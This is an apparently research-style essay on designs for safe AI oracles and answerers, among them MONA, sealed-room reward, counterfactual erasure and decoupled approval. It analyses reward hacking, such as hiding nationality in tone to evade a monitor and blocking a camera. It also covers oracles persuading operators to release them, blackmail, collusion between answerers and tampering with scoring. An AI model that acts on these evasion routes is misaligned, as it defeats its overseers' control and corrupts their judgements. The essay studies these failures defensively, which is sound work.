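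In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. Given the same income and expenses, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio" for a Welsh applicant and "very little disposable income" for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its performance.

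The third setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used a box to block the camera and then pushed two boxes into the hole, for twice the reward. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and did not block the camera.

Blocking the camera is a fair model of the digest, because both earn reward by changing how well the result is observed. But an answerer takes only one action per episode, so the short-sighted half of MONA makes no difference to it. The foundation can borrow the other half and have judges give their grade before the project can affect them. Farquhar and colleagues are clear that this leaves a system with a reason to make a single action look good to its overseer, so grading in advance does nothing about the theory's endorsement points.

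### Approval that lets the outcome back in

This protection is easy to undo by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan experiment in which a fixed copy of the model finished the task and approval was based on its decision. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because that steered the fixed copy towards the decision that earned the most reward. The approval no longer measured whether the rewritten application seemed good to a person.

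The MONA paper lists several ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer judges whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive because it rules out plans that the overseer could recognise as good but couldn't carry out. The next option is the overseer's own estimate of an action's usefulness, which the paper suggests will often be the right choice. The overseer can also hand the estimate to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. In the loan example, traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward without mentioning that anything was wrong. In the last option, the overseer waits for the real outcome, and MONA becomes ordinary training.

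The foundation would make the same mistake as the traders if it asked experts to predict the grade the panel will give the digest in a year. An honest forecast would be 9, or 8 with blinding, because the experts would account for the effect of charm on the panel. The answerer would then have the same incentive as before. The foundation should instead ask the experts how good the digest's summaries will be.

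### A judge who cannot leave the room

The sealed-room design prevents the answer from affecting anything outside before the judge has given the reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) puts the system's computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining reward in it is 0. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and the door locks again.

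Suppose an episode has ten rewards and the operator leaves after six. The last four are then 0, and the first six can't change. Because the system maximises only the rewards of that episode, it would gain nothing by persuading the operator to do anything outside, even to seize a power station for it. It does have a reason to keep the operator in the room, so the episode also has a time limit.

Cohen and colleagues sketch a way to seal off the operator, who sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into a vacuum, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the whole setup. They think a nation or a large company could afford it.

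A room isn't enough if the system is wrong about where its reward comes from. It might believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer, which somebody could alter after the operator leaves. It would then have a reason to influence what the operator does outside. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the system favour theories of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that a theory that tracks events outside the room needs more memory than one that treats the outside as frozen until the door opens. Under that assumption, they prove that a system with a strong enough preference for low-memory theories will almost certainly end up with one that gives it no reason to influence the outside world. Their evidence for the assumption is slight. In ten simulated environments, successful programs tended to use larger networks when the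 environment was larger. The algorithm also requires far too much computation for any computer to run.

The room doesn't ensure that the system's advice is good. Cohen and colleagues concede that the system has an incentive to be convincing, and that it will be correct only so far as the operator can tell the difference. They suggest using the next episode to ask for the best argument against a proposal, so that operators gradually become better judges. They also consider blackmail, where the system threatens to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Since the system can act only through the operator, the operator could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing.

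An answerer that returns only a number can't argue or threaten, so the list and the room work well together. The foundation could do without the explosives and bring the panel together for a day with the pick and several decoys, take away the judges' phones, and let nobody leave until the grades are in. The judges could use any evidence they can produce in the room. That suits an entry like "Bug Finder" much better than a year-long project, since experts may be able to confirm a fault in a program in an afternoon.

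### When judges misjudge the future

Early grades are only as accurate as the judges' predictions. Suppose the blind panel doubts that a cheap test can work outside a laboratory and gives the lead test 5.5 instead of 7. The digest and the theory still get 5 and 6, so the answerer picks the theory. Or suppose the panel correctly gives the lead test 7, but attractive sample pages persuade it to give the digest 7.5. The digest wins again, although nobody has yet read it in everyday use.

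These errors replace the effects on judges and work the same way. The same limit on lost merit therefore applies, using the gap between the largest and smallest errors instead of the gap between the effects. The lead test is sure to win only if the gap in errors is less than 1 point.

A grading error helps a proposal only if the answerer can predict it. When the panel is as likely to give two points too many as two too few, and nobody can tell which in advance, the expected grade doesn't change. But a panel's regular mistakes, such as overrating attractive samples, will show up in its past grades, and an answerer that has trained on those grades will learn to use them.

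Early grading also gives the answerer no reason to use knowledge the judges lack. Even if the answerer could tell that a strange proposal would succeed, it would have no reason to pick it unless the judges could see why. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA would have had great difficulty producing that move, since no human overseer would have approved it in advance. They therefore recommended MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow, and not for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes people could usually still catch.

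In their grid experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA could tolerate some error in the overseer's estimates. When they added noise to those estimates, the most short-sighted agents failed more often. But even with a lot of noise, agents allowed to plan a few steps further ahead could get good results without blocking the camera.

A small follow-up, Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), was less encouraging. It used the same grid but replaced the perfect overseer with simple programs trained on examples to recognise good and bad behaviour. In the original data, ordinary training produced the camera trick in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. With learned approval, Heath's best run never used the trick, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about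 a million in the original, and ran most of his settings only once. As Heath says, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether imperfect approval is safe. It does suggest approval good enough to be useful may be hard to build.

An answerer helps the foundation only when grading proposals properly takes a lot of work. Otherwise, the judges could grade all forty in advance and choose the best. If the panel needs a hundred hours to examine one proposal, grading all forty would take 4,000 hours, while grading the answerer's pick and three decoys would take 400. The answerer then has a reason to find the proposal that will look best after a hundred hours of scrutiny, which is a much better guide to merit than a quick reading.

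### Waiting for the results

Most of the contest's designs, including "Consequentialist", let the judges see what happened before they score. This removes the need for foresight and protects against a different kind of bad pick, one that looks good in the proposal but turns out badly. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a method by Liang and colleagues that discourages flattery in chatbots in this way. Raters see a simulation of what would follow from the chatbot's advice before they rate it, so advice that is pleasant to hear but leads to a bad purchase gets a low rating. Farquhar and colleagues object that this rewards a system for anything that makes the outcome look good, as in their loan experiment with the fixed copy, and they would rather find another way to reduce flattery.

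The foundation's choice between early and late grading depends on what is on the list. If blind judges grade late, the most merit the foundation can lose is the gap between the largest and smallest execution effects, which is 3 points in the example. If they grade early, it is the gap between the largest and smallest errors of foresight. Early grading therefore gives the better guarantee if those errors differ by less than 3 points across proposals. But if the foundation has already taken the digest off the list, the execution effects are all 0, and late grading favours the lead test without requiring the panel to foresee anything.

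When a project like the digest has to stay on the list, the foundation can also give the late grading to a panel abroad whose members haven't used any of the projects. But someone still has to write the panel's files, and if that person has been reading the digest every morning, their description of how useful it was may lead the panel to add the three points back.

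## Scoring only in randomly chosen episodes

Blinding and early grading limit how much the AI's pick can influence the judges. Erasure deletes the pick in every scored episode before anyone reads it, so nobody can act on it.

### Why the system answers as if unread

Suppose people want a forecast of some number *F*, such as a company's profit in three months' time. The system gives an answer *o*, a program stores it, and a random draw decides whether erasure occurs. Armstrong and O'Rourke define the reward as

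*R* = *I*ₑ × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *I*ₑ is 1 if erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and *S* is a proper scoring rule, such as negative squared error. Without erasure, the system gets 0 and shuts down, and people read the answer only after that. With erasure, an automatic process waits for the real profit, compares it with the stored answer and gives the system the score.

Let *k* be the chance of erasure. The draw doesn't depend on the answer, so the expected reward is

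*k* × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | erasure]

The factor *k* is the same for every answer and doesn't affect which one is best. In an erased episode nobody reads *o*, so *o* can't change *F* either. With the squared error, the expected score in those episodes is

−(*o* − *μ*)² − *V*

where *μ* is the average profit when nobody has read the forecast and *V* is its variance. In the example of the vaccine and the battery, the forecaster gained by changing the second term, because its forecasts decided which project the foundation funded. Here the system can't affect *V*, so it earns the most by answering *μ*. It forecasts what would happen if nobody ever saw the forecast.

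### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw the forecast, the first company made 25, the second made 24, and so on down to 0. When people did see it, investors and customers reacted, and the company made 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the network forecast 6, the real profit was

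0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

The network learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the others, where a perfectly trained network forecasts the usual profit and the real profit turns out 30% higher. Across the 26 companies, that gives an average squared error of about 19.

An oracle scored on forecasts that people read could avoid this error. It would forecast 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would be exactly right, but it would itself cause 4.5 of the 10.5. A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to produce such a result, but its forecasts are wrong once people read them.

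Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, thinks this drawback is too serious, because anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, and the oracle's answer assumes nobody will. He prefers forecasts that remain true after people read them. But there may be several such forecasts, as with the shaky bank, and an oracle that picks one is deciding what happens. Heitzig therefore wants the oracle to report a set of probabilities that a fixed rule determines, so the oracle has nothing to choose. In simple cases, the set is a range from the forecast that would be correct if nobody read it to the forecast that would be correct if people did. For the company above, that would be 6 to 10.5, if investors react to a range in the way he assumes.

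His objection matters less to someone choosing from a list, as long as the reward is top answer preserving. The reward for choosing among the companies in the experiment would meet that condition, because publicity raises every company's profit by the same 30%.

### Read mode and reward mode

A drawing makes it easier to see why erasure works. A causal influence diagram has an arrow from one thing to another whenever the first affects the second, and it marks the system's decision and its reward. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, prove a simple rule for such diagrams. A system can gain from controlling something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. (They first delete arrows that carry information the system has no use for.)

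For an ordinary oracle, the chain runs

answer → state of the world → reward

The first arrow gives the system the ability to influence the world, and the second gives it an incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues describe the counterfactual oracle as using a coin toss to choose between two modes, each of which removes one arrow.

| Mode | Can the answer affect the world? | Can the world affect the reward? |
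|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Read mode | Yes | No, because the reward is always 0 |
| Reward mode | No, because nobody reads the answer | Yes |

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) puts both modes in one diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer only in the real copy, and only the imaginary copy has an arrow to the reward.

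These diagrams are reliable only if they include every relevant arrow. In the forum discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one participant asks how anyone could build a scoring machine that a superintelligence couldn't tamper with, especially when people have promised not to look. If the answer can interfere with the machine, the diagrams are missing an arrow from the answer to the machine.

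The fixed answer list leaves very little to attack in automatic scoring. In one entry in *Contest*, Wei_Dai proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best future posts on a forum, with a learned model to judge how similar the predictions were to the real posts. Wei_Dai warned that the oracle might write text that attacks the model. For an answerer, the scoring machine only has to check whether two numbers between 1 and 40 are equal.

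### Grading an answer that nobody may see

The automatic system can look up a company's profit, but judges have to assess whether a research project was worth funding. They can't grade the hidden pick without learning what it is, and once they knew the AI had picked that project, the endorsement effect would return. If the foundation then funded it, the execution effect would return too.

Armstrong and O'Rourke say that in an erased episode, people must do something that reveals how good the answer was. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, people have to test the treatment. *Contest* gives an example in which the oracle has to name the team it expects to beat the others most consistently. If people don't see the oracle's answer, they fund two random teams for a year and have human judges compare them.

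There are two ways to apply this to a list. In *label matching*, the judges choose the best option themselves, and the answerer earns a reward if its hidden pick matches theirs. In *substitute scoring*, people carry out and grade a randomly chosen option, and the answerer earns that grade if the option matches its hidden pick.

### Label matching

Label matching is ordinary supervised learning, in which people show a system the right answers, with one extra precaution. Paul Christiano described it in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. After the system answers a question, a random draw decides whether people will label that question, which means working out the answer themselves. If the system can't predict the draw, the questions it trains on can't differ noticeably from the questions people use it for, so a system that does well on the first kind must do well on the second. Christiano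 thinks this is more protection than most systems need, but that it is useful to know that an almost perfectly robust method exists that takes few resources.

Wei_Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that this is the same design as Armstrong's. Erasure means that the draw has selected the episode for training. Wei_Dai adds that the people who write the labels may see the question, but the system's answer must not affect them.

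Suppose the foundation erases 1% of episodes. In an erased year, the panel spends a hundred hours on each of the forty proposals and chooses the best. The foundation funds the panel's choice, and a program gives the answerer a reward of 1 if it picked the same proposal and 0 otherwise. In the other years, the foundation funds the answerer's pick.

This removes both effects on the judges, because they don't know what the AI picked and they choose before anyone has read the digest. If they judge the proposals correctly, they choose the lead test, and the AI learns to do the same. The foundation loses little in an erased year, because it still funds a project that people have chosen carefully. The 4,000 hours of work are needed in only one in a hundred episodes, so the average is 40 hours an episode, compared with 400 for blind early grading of the pick and three decoys.

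The developers also learn the right answer, or at least the panel's answer, from every erased episode, whatever the system picked. They don't have to wait for the system to find it by trial and error.

The disadvantage is that the answerer gains nothing by judging better than the panel. In *Contest*, someone suggested having an expert write an essay and rewarding the oracle for writing a similar one, but noted that this "only gives you human levels of performance". As with early grading, if the panel underrates the lead test, the answerer will pick the theory even when it can tell that the test is the better choice. But 4,000 hours of human work is a fairly high standard, and the counterfactual entries Armstrong praised in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* were also designed to produce nothing better than human work.

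A reward for matching has a smaller fault, which is easy to repair. It gives the second-best proposal no more than the worst. Suppose the list includes two similar tests for lead, and the answerer thinks the panel has a 40% chance of choosing the theory, 35% the first test and 25% the second. It will pick the theory, even if every panel that prefers a lead test would rank the theory last. Since the panel examines all forty proposals anyway, it can grade each one, and the program can set the answerer's reward to the grade of its hidden pick.

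### Substitute scoring

Substitute scoring can reward the answerer for knowing more than the judges, because they see the results before they grade. A user called sandfort proposed it in *Contest*, as a way to turn any low-bandwidth oracle into a counterfactual one. When erasure occurs, people draw a random option *l* from the list and work out the reward *R*(*l*) that it would earn. The oracle's own reward for its hidden answer *o* is then

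*R*′(*o*) = *R*(*l*) if *o* = *l*, and −∞ otherwise

One attraction is that people almost never have to grade anything, which is why sandfort also suggested running many such oracles in sequence to build up a long answer.

The formula doesn't work as posted. With 16 options, any answer has a 15 in 16 chance of missing the draw and receiving −∞. Even a small chance of −∞ makes the expected reward −∞, so every answer has the same expected reward and the oracle has no reason to prefer a good one.

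Any finite number in place of −∞ repairs it. Let *c* be the reward for a mismatch, *n* the number of options, and *r*(*o*) the average grade of option *o* when people carry it out after a draw. The expected reward is

*k* × [*r*(*o*)/*n* + *c*(*n* − 1)/*n*]

The second term is the same for every answer, because a fair draw misses each option equally often. Only *r*(*o*) differs, so the best answer is the option with the highest expected grade. The oracle can't do anything to avoid a mismatch, so there is no reason to make the penalty severe. *c* doesn't have to be low, either. If *c* were twice the highest possible grade, a mismatch would give the oracle a higher reward than any graded answer, but no answer would make a mismatch more likely.

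The draw has to be fair. If the foundation gave its favourite projects a higher chance of being drawn, those projects would match more often, and the foundation would have to correct for this by weighting the scores, as Chen and colleagues do. The foundation must also be willing to carry out whatever the draw selects, including the worst option on the list.

Another entrant in *Contest* had a similar idea for free text. People generate a random text and check whether it correctly answers their question. The oracle earns a reward if the text is correct and matches its prediction. The oracle has no special reason to predict a text that would persuade people to release the oracle, because its prediction doesn't affect which text people generate. But a random text of only 40 bits matches a given prediction about once in a trillion attempts.

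### What a matched score costs

With 16 options and a 1% chance of erasure, the draw matches the answerer's pick in one episode out of 1,600. If the foundation asks one question a year, it will wait an average of 1,600 years for an informative score.

One score isn't enough to train a system. Suppose one project averages 7 and another averages 6, and individual grades have a standard deviation of 2. Developers need about 32 grades of each project before the difference reaches twice its standard error. Since only one draw in 16 matches, that takes about 512 erased episodes per project, or 1,024 in total. At a 1% erasure rate, developers would have to run about 102,400 episodes, compared with 64 if people graded every pick.

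This estimate assumes that developers ignore the mismatches. If they train on all the rewards from erased episodes, the value of *c* matters a lot, even though it doesn't affect which answer is best.

| Reward for a mismatch | Erased episodes needed for each project |
|---|---|
| None (developers skip the episode) | 512 |
| 6.5 | about 540 |
| 0 | about 5,600 |
| −1,000 | about 120 million |

When *c* is close to a typical grade, a mismatch scores about the same as an ordinary result and adds little noise. When *c* is −1,000, the noise from the random draw is far larger than the one-point difference between the projects. If a designer replaced −∞ with a very large penalty, the formula would be correct, but no developer could use it.

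Developers face a similar choice about the 99% of episodes without erasure, for which Armstrong and O'Rourke give a reward of 0. In *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one participant worries that so many zeros could mislead the training process so that the oracle never learns. Another asks why developers wouldn't just skip the training step in those episodes, which seems better. The first participant also fears that an oracle that learns this slowly might accidentally send a dangerous message while it is still trying answers at random, a risk that an approved list removes.

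The foundation could get scores faster by erasing more often. If half of all episodes ended in erasure, there would be a match every 32 episodes, but half of the AI's advice would go unread, and each match would still require 16 randomly chosen projects. The foundation could instead run all 16 projects in a single erased episode and reward the answerer with the grade of its hidden pick. With one episode in 100 erased, this would give a useful score every 100 episodes instead of every 1,600, along with grades for the other 15 projects. But the foundation would need the money, staff and judges for 16 projects at once.

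Substitute scoring is therefore best suited to short lists and quick questions. If experts can check one part of a program for bugs in an afternoon, 1,024 erased episodes would take 1,024 afternoons of work, which a large software company might accept. If each episode instead required a year-long research project, the same number would take 1,024 years of work, which is impractical.

### The digest still wins

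When the foundation funds a project because of a random draw, its judges know that the AI's opinion did not affect the decision, so the endorsement effect disappears. This is better than blinding with decoys, where judges may still guess which project the AI picked.

The execution effect remains, because people still carry out the project they grade. If the draw selects the digest, the judges spend a year with it and give it 3 extra points. The expected grades are the same as under blinding, 7 for the lead test, 8 for the digest and 6 for the theory, so the answerer picks the digest. The answerer can't cause the foundation to run the digest in an erased episode, but if the foundation happens to run it, the answerer receives the inflated grade for a matching pick.

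Removing the execution effect requires the judges to grade a different project from the one that affects them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this in training. At each step, the system independently chooses two actions by the same method. It carries out the first, and people say how much they approve of the second. Training then makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the approval.

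Suppose running the digest put the panel in such a good mood that it gave 3 extra points to every proposal. In ordinary training, only the digest would benefit, because the panel would grade the digest whenever the foundation ran it. With two independent choices, the extra points go to whichever proposal the panel is grading, so the digest gains no advantage. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training step is then the same as it would be without tampering. They also tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents could tamper with their feedback. Standard agents tampered, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided it and still did their task well.

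The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every grade. That isn't true of the digest, whose charm only raises its own grade. The method still helps, because the panel has been using the digest only in episodes where the first choice was also the digest. If the system chooses it with probability *p*, its average grade is

5 + 3*p*

If a system starts by choosing the three projects equally often, the digest averages 6 and the lead test averages 7, so training moves the system towards the lead test. But once *p* is above two thirds, the digest has the higher average, and a system that already strongly prefers it will continue to do so. The method also requires judges who can assess a proposal that nobody is carrying out, which is the main weakness of early grading too.

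### Testing the claim that it is "not any safer"

In the entry, sandfort wrote that the hybrid is "not any safer" than an ordinary low-bandwidth oracle, and explained why in a footnote. A counterfactual oracle that is uncertain about the future has to consider many possibilities. In some of them, people already believe the answer for other reasons, and their belief makes it come true. The answer scores highly in those cases, so the oracle may favour self-confirming answers even though nobody will read them.

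Suppose a fourth project, D, would develop a common format for scientific data. It deserves a grade of 9 if researchers adopt the format and 2 if they don't, and they will adopt it only if they expect others to. If the AI picks D and its pick becomes public, researchers expect others to adopt the format, so they adopt it too. An ordinary answerer can therefore earn 9 by picking D, compared with 7 for the lead test.

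With substitute scoring, the AI's pick is secret. If there is a 30% chance that researchers would adopt the format anyway, D's expected grade is

0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1

This is more than the 2 D would get if adoption were impossible, so uncertainty helps D, as the footnote says. But D beats the lead test only if the chance of adoption is above 5 in 7, or about 71%, and D is then a good choice even without the AI's help.

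In a later correction, sandfort says the footnote is true only in certain cases, because many other futures could also have high scores. The effect is strong when the oracle is mainly uncertain about things its answer would influence, and when self-confirming answers score higher than any alternative. D meets both conditions, since the uncertainty is about what researchers will believe and 9 is the highest score available. Substitution still prevents the answerer from creating that belief.

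So the original remark is too pessimistic about influence that comes from announcing the pick. It is right about the digest, which wins under either design, though not for the reason given in the footnote. It is also right about an option that would let a hostile AI take over the scoring, because if people carried out that option after a draw, the AI could still give the maximum reward for a matching pick.

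The entry also proposes a safeguard for longer answers. A second oracle predicts the first one's score, and people discard the answer if the prediction is too far below the maximum. With the foundation's three projects, a rule that discards anything more than 2 points below 10 would reject the lead test, which scores 7, and accept the digest, which scores 8. The rule can detect uncertainty, but not whether a project is good or merely appealing.

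### Erased years are unusual years

If the foundation has followed the AI's advice for decades, an erased year will be unusual. The staff will know that a lottery chose their project, and some of the best may ask for a transfer. Donors may withhold donations until the AI is back. The AI learns only from erased years, so it learns which project would do best under those conditions.

This does no harm if every project suffers equally. But suppose that the digest is off the list, and that low morale among the engineers lowers the lead test's score by 1.5 points, while the lone mathematician behind the fisheries theory is hardly affected. The lead test now gets 5.5 and the theory 6, so the answerer recommends the theory even in ordinary years, when the engineers would not be demoralised and the lead test would get 7.

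Attempts to improve erased episodes can also make them stranger. One participant in *Contest* suggested "erasure insurance", which would pay for a random project whenever an erasure occurred. But the grades would then come from a foundation with extra money, and an expensive project might do well only for that reason. The foundation also can't replace a missing answer by asking a second oracle, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which the foundation had read the second one's answer.

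The program could also keep the erasure secret. In another of sandfort's entries, people don't learn about the erasure until the episode is over, so they behave as they normally would. If the foundation's program announced the randomly drawn project as if the AI had picked it, the staff would work as hard as in any other year. But the judges would also think that the AI had almost certainly picked the project, and the scores would go back to 7, 9 and 8.

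The foundation can avoid this by telling the project's staff about the erasure only at the end of the year, but telling a separate panel at the start that the project came from a draw. The panel and the staff must have no contact during that year, which also helps weaken execution effects.

### Erasure inside a model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, avoids real erasures. His oracle has a model of the world learned from observation. Before the oracle answers a question, its planning software copies the model and changes the copy so that people always see a blank screen. The software finds the answer that would best predict events in that copy, then displays it to real people. They can read every answer, and nobody has to run a random project.

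The model has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank, but it never observes this if real people always see an answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which also suggests asking questions as if the system would delete its output, warns about a related problem: if the imagined situation contradicts everything in the training data, any probability might look correct. Real erasures solve this by providing examples, and Holtman describes them as a kind of exploration. As a substitute, he suggests that the system learn from how people behave when they have just read the answer to a different question, because they then know as little about the current question as they would after seeing a blank screen.

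Holtman's design works only if people can edit the model separately from the rest of the system, which they can't do if the system has just learned to give answers that earn rewards. Also, if the foundation asked such an oracle to forecast its panel's grades after a year, an accurate forecast would include the digest's 3 extra points, as an honest expert's would.

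## Keeping each reward separate, and what training produces

Blinding, early grading and erasure each protect a single grade. They work only if the answerer optimizes for that grade and no later one. A system that optimized for its total reward over many years could get round all three.

A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the forum post in which Armstrong announced the two designs, described how a counterfactual oracle could answer every question with the message that would persuade people to release it. Eventually there would be no erasure, people would read the message, and the oracle would get the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before anybody reads the message, so an oracle with an episodic reward has no incentive to influence what happens next. Another commenter asked whether this just assumes that the AI will behave well. Armstrong answered that people give the oracle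 its reward, so they can define the reward one episode at a time and train the oracle that way.

Suppose the foundation uses label matching and erases 1% of years. An answerer that names the best project matches the panel's choice half the time. Naming the research digest never matches, but a panel that reads the digest every morning becomes so predictable that the answerer could match 90% of its later choices. Naming the digest lowers this year's expected reward by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If the foundation then funds it, as it does 99% of the time, expected reward rises by 0.01 × 0.4 in each of the next nine years. Allowing for the 1% chance that it doesn't, the expected gain is about 0.036. An answerer that counts only this year's reward therefore names the best project, while one that counts all ten years names the digest. Erasing fewer years barely changes the comparison, because it shrinks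 the gain and the loss by about the same proportion.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe two other long-term aims. An oracle that wanted the highest total accuracy would try to bring about a rapid stream of easy questions. One that wanted the lowest total error would try to stop people asking it anything.

### Two halves of one answer

Separate answerers can cause the same trouble as one long-sighted answerer. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a designer who is confident that no 5-bit message can do harm, but whose question needs a 10-bit answer. The designer asks two answerers for 5 bits each. Each answerer picks one of 32 harmless halves, but the halves can combine into 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, some of which may be dangerous.

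If people can't judge one half without the other, they have to reward both answerers for the whole. Suppose each answerer gets 0.8 for an honest whole, 1 for a harmful message that leads to their release, and nothing if one half is honest and the other harmful. If an answerer thinks there is a probability *q* that its partner will supply a harmful half, its expected reward is *q* for doing the same and 0.8(1 − *q*) for being honest. Collusion therefore has the higher expected reward once *q* is above about 44%. Two copies of the same system have good reason to expect each other to make the same choice.

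Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule is to score one answerer and shut it down before starting the next. People check the first half of the message and reward the answerer that gave it before shutting it down, so that answerer can't gain from anything that happens to its half later. Its partner then chooses among only 32 whole messages, and people can read all of them before switching the partner on.

Half an answer may be hard to grade. Suppose the foundation sorts 1,024 proposals into 32 folders of 32, and asks one answerer to choose a folder and another to choose a proposal inside it. It could grade the first choice by funding a random proposal from the folder, but that rewards choosing the folder with the best average. A folder with one project worth 9 and thirty-one worth 4 averages about 4.2, so a folder full of 5s beats it and the best project is never considered. Separate rewards suit questions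 whose parts people can check one at a time, such as which half of a program contains a bug.

Picks that are harmless individually can also combine to cause harm over several years of ordinary funding. One proposal might put a laboratory's machines under the control of a program, and another might connect that laboratory to the internet. Rewarding each pick separately removes the system's incentive to set up such a pair, but the pair could still come about by accident. Reviewers should therefore consider how the proposals on each new list might interact with projects already under way.

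### Asking again after an erasure

Counterfactual oracles also need a rule that when an erasure hides one oracle's answer, people must not put the same question to another oracle. Let *E*₁ be the erasure of the first oracle's answer and *E*₂ the erasure of its replacement's. The first oracle forecasts E[*F* | *E*₁], the average outcome when nobody reads its answer, whether or not anyone reads the replacement's. People want E[*F* | *E*₁, *E*₂], the average outcome when nobody reads either answer.

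In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, one company makes 6 if nobody sees a forecast. With the ban in place, the oracle forecasts 6. But if people keep asking new oracles until they get an answer, each oracle forecasts on the assumption that they will read a successor's forecast, and so does each successor. Their forecasts agree only at 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the counterfactual design was supposed to rule out.

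A commenter under *Oracle paper* suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will be erased too, so that people could safely ask again. Armstrong objected that with *n* questions and an erasure rate of *k*, the probability that every answer is erased is *k*ⁿ. At a 1% rate, three erasures in a row happen once in a million times, and the oracle's answers would describe that odd situation, in which the person asking is very frustrated. He would rather make erasure rarer than allow repeat questions.

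People may also break the ban without noticing. Rubi and Johannes expect that users will want every answer, and so will ask a hidden question again in different words. Suppose an erasure hides the pick from forty proposals. If the foundation then asks which of its ten water projects is best, it has repeated part of the hidden question.

### A hundred answers in a row

In *Contest*, sandfort wanted to get long answers from short lists by running many answerers in sequence with substitute scoring and stopping at the first erasure. In one example, each answerer gives a piece of advice on making a better processor. If an erasure occurs, people try to build the processor with the advice they have so far and use its performance as the score. If none occurs, they have a complete guide.

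With a 1% erasure rate, ten answerers in a row all go unscored 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), and a hundred all go unscored 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If each chooses from 32 options, a hundred answers carry 500 bits, enough for a message of about 100 letters and spaces. The combined answer can therefore be long even though each choice comes from a short list, so safety depends on whether any answerer gains by adding a piece of a harmful message.

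Suppose a ten-part message would persuade people to release the system, but the first nine parts do nothing without the tenth. The fourth answerer is scored only if an erasure hides its answer, and the run then stops, so no later answerer can complete the message. The fourth answerer's best choice is therefore the option that would help the processor most when added to the three pieces of advice people have already read. Part four of the harmful message does nothing for a processor, so choosing it would lower the expected score. The same is true for every answerer up to the ninth.

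If the first nine parts of a harmful message were already in place, the tenth answerer would name the last one. After an erasure, people might draw that part at random, read the whole message and release the system, which would then earn the maximum reward for a matching pick. But the earlier answerers had no reason to supply the other nine parts. If useful advice coincides with the next harmful part only by chance, one time in 32, the probability of this happening nine times in a row is about 1 in 35 trillion.

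An answerer therefore gains from adding part of a message only when that part raises the score by itself. This is unlikely if the score is the processor's speed, measured by an instrument. But if people grade the guide by how much it impresses them, a slightly flattering fourth answer gets a higher reward than a plain one, and the fifth can build on it. The finished guide may then be very persuasive even though no answerer planned it. Rewarding all hundred answerers on the finished guide's grade alone would be worse, because each could then gain by supplying its part of a harmful message, as with the two halves.

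Long runs are also hard to train. A score for the hundredth place requires 99 answers without an erasure, then an erasure, then a random draw that matches one option out of 32. That happens about once in 8,700 runs. Cutting the erasure rate to 0.1% would let 90% of runs finish, but a score for the hundredth place would then take about 35,000 runs. Developers could use one system in every place, so that it learned from all the scores, but copies of one system are also the most likely to act as a team.

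### Oracles with different owners

Another group's oracle can still cause problems for an operator who follows all these rules. A commenter under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that several groups may build counterfactual oracles without sharing a random draw. When one group's answer is withheld, the public still reads the others'. Rubi and Johannes give the example of OpenAI and DeepMind each asking an oracle about semiconductor prices.

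Suppose two firms forecast the profit of the company that usually makes 6. If the public sees any forecasts, the company makes 4.2 plus 0.6 times their average. Each firm erases 1% of its forecasts independently. In 99% of one firm's erased episodes, the public is reading the other firm's forecast, so both oracles learn to give the value

*x* = 0.99(4.2 + 0.6*x*) + 0.01 × 6

or about 10.4. If the firms used the same draw, both forecasts would disappear together and each oracle would learn to say 6.

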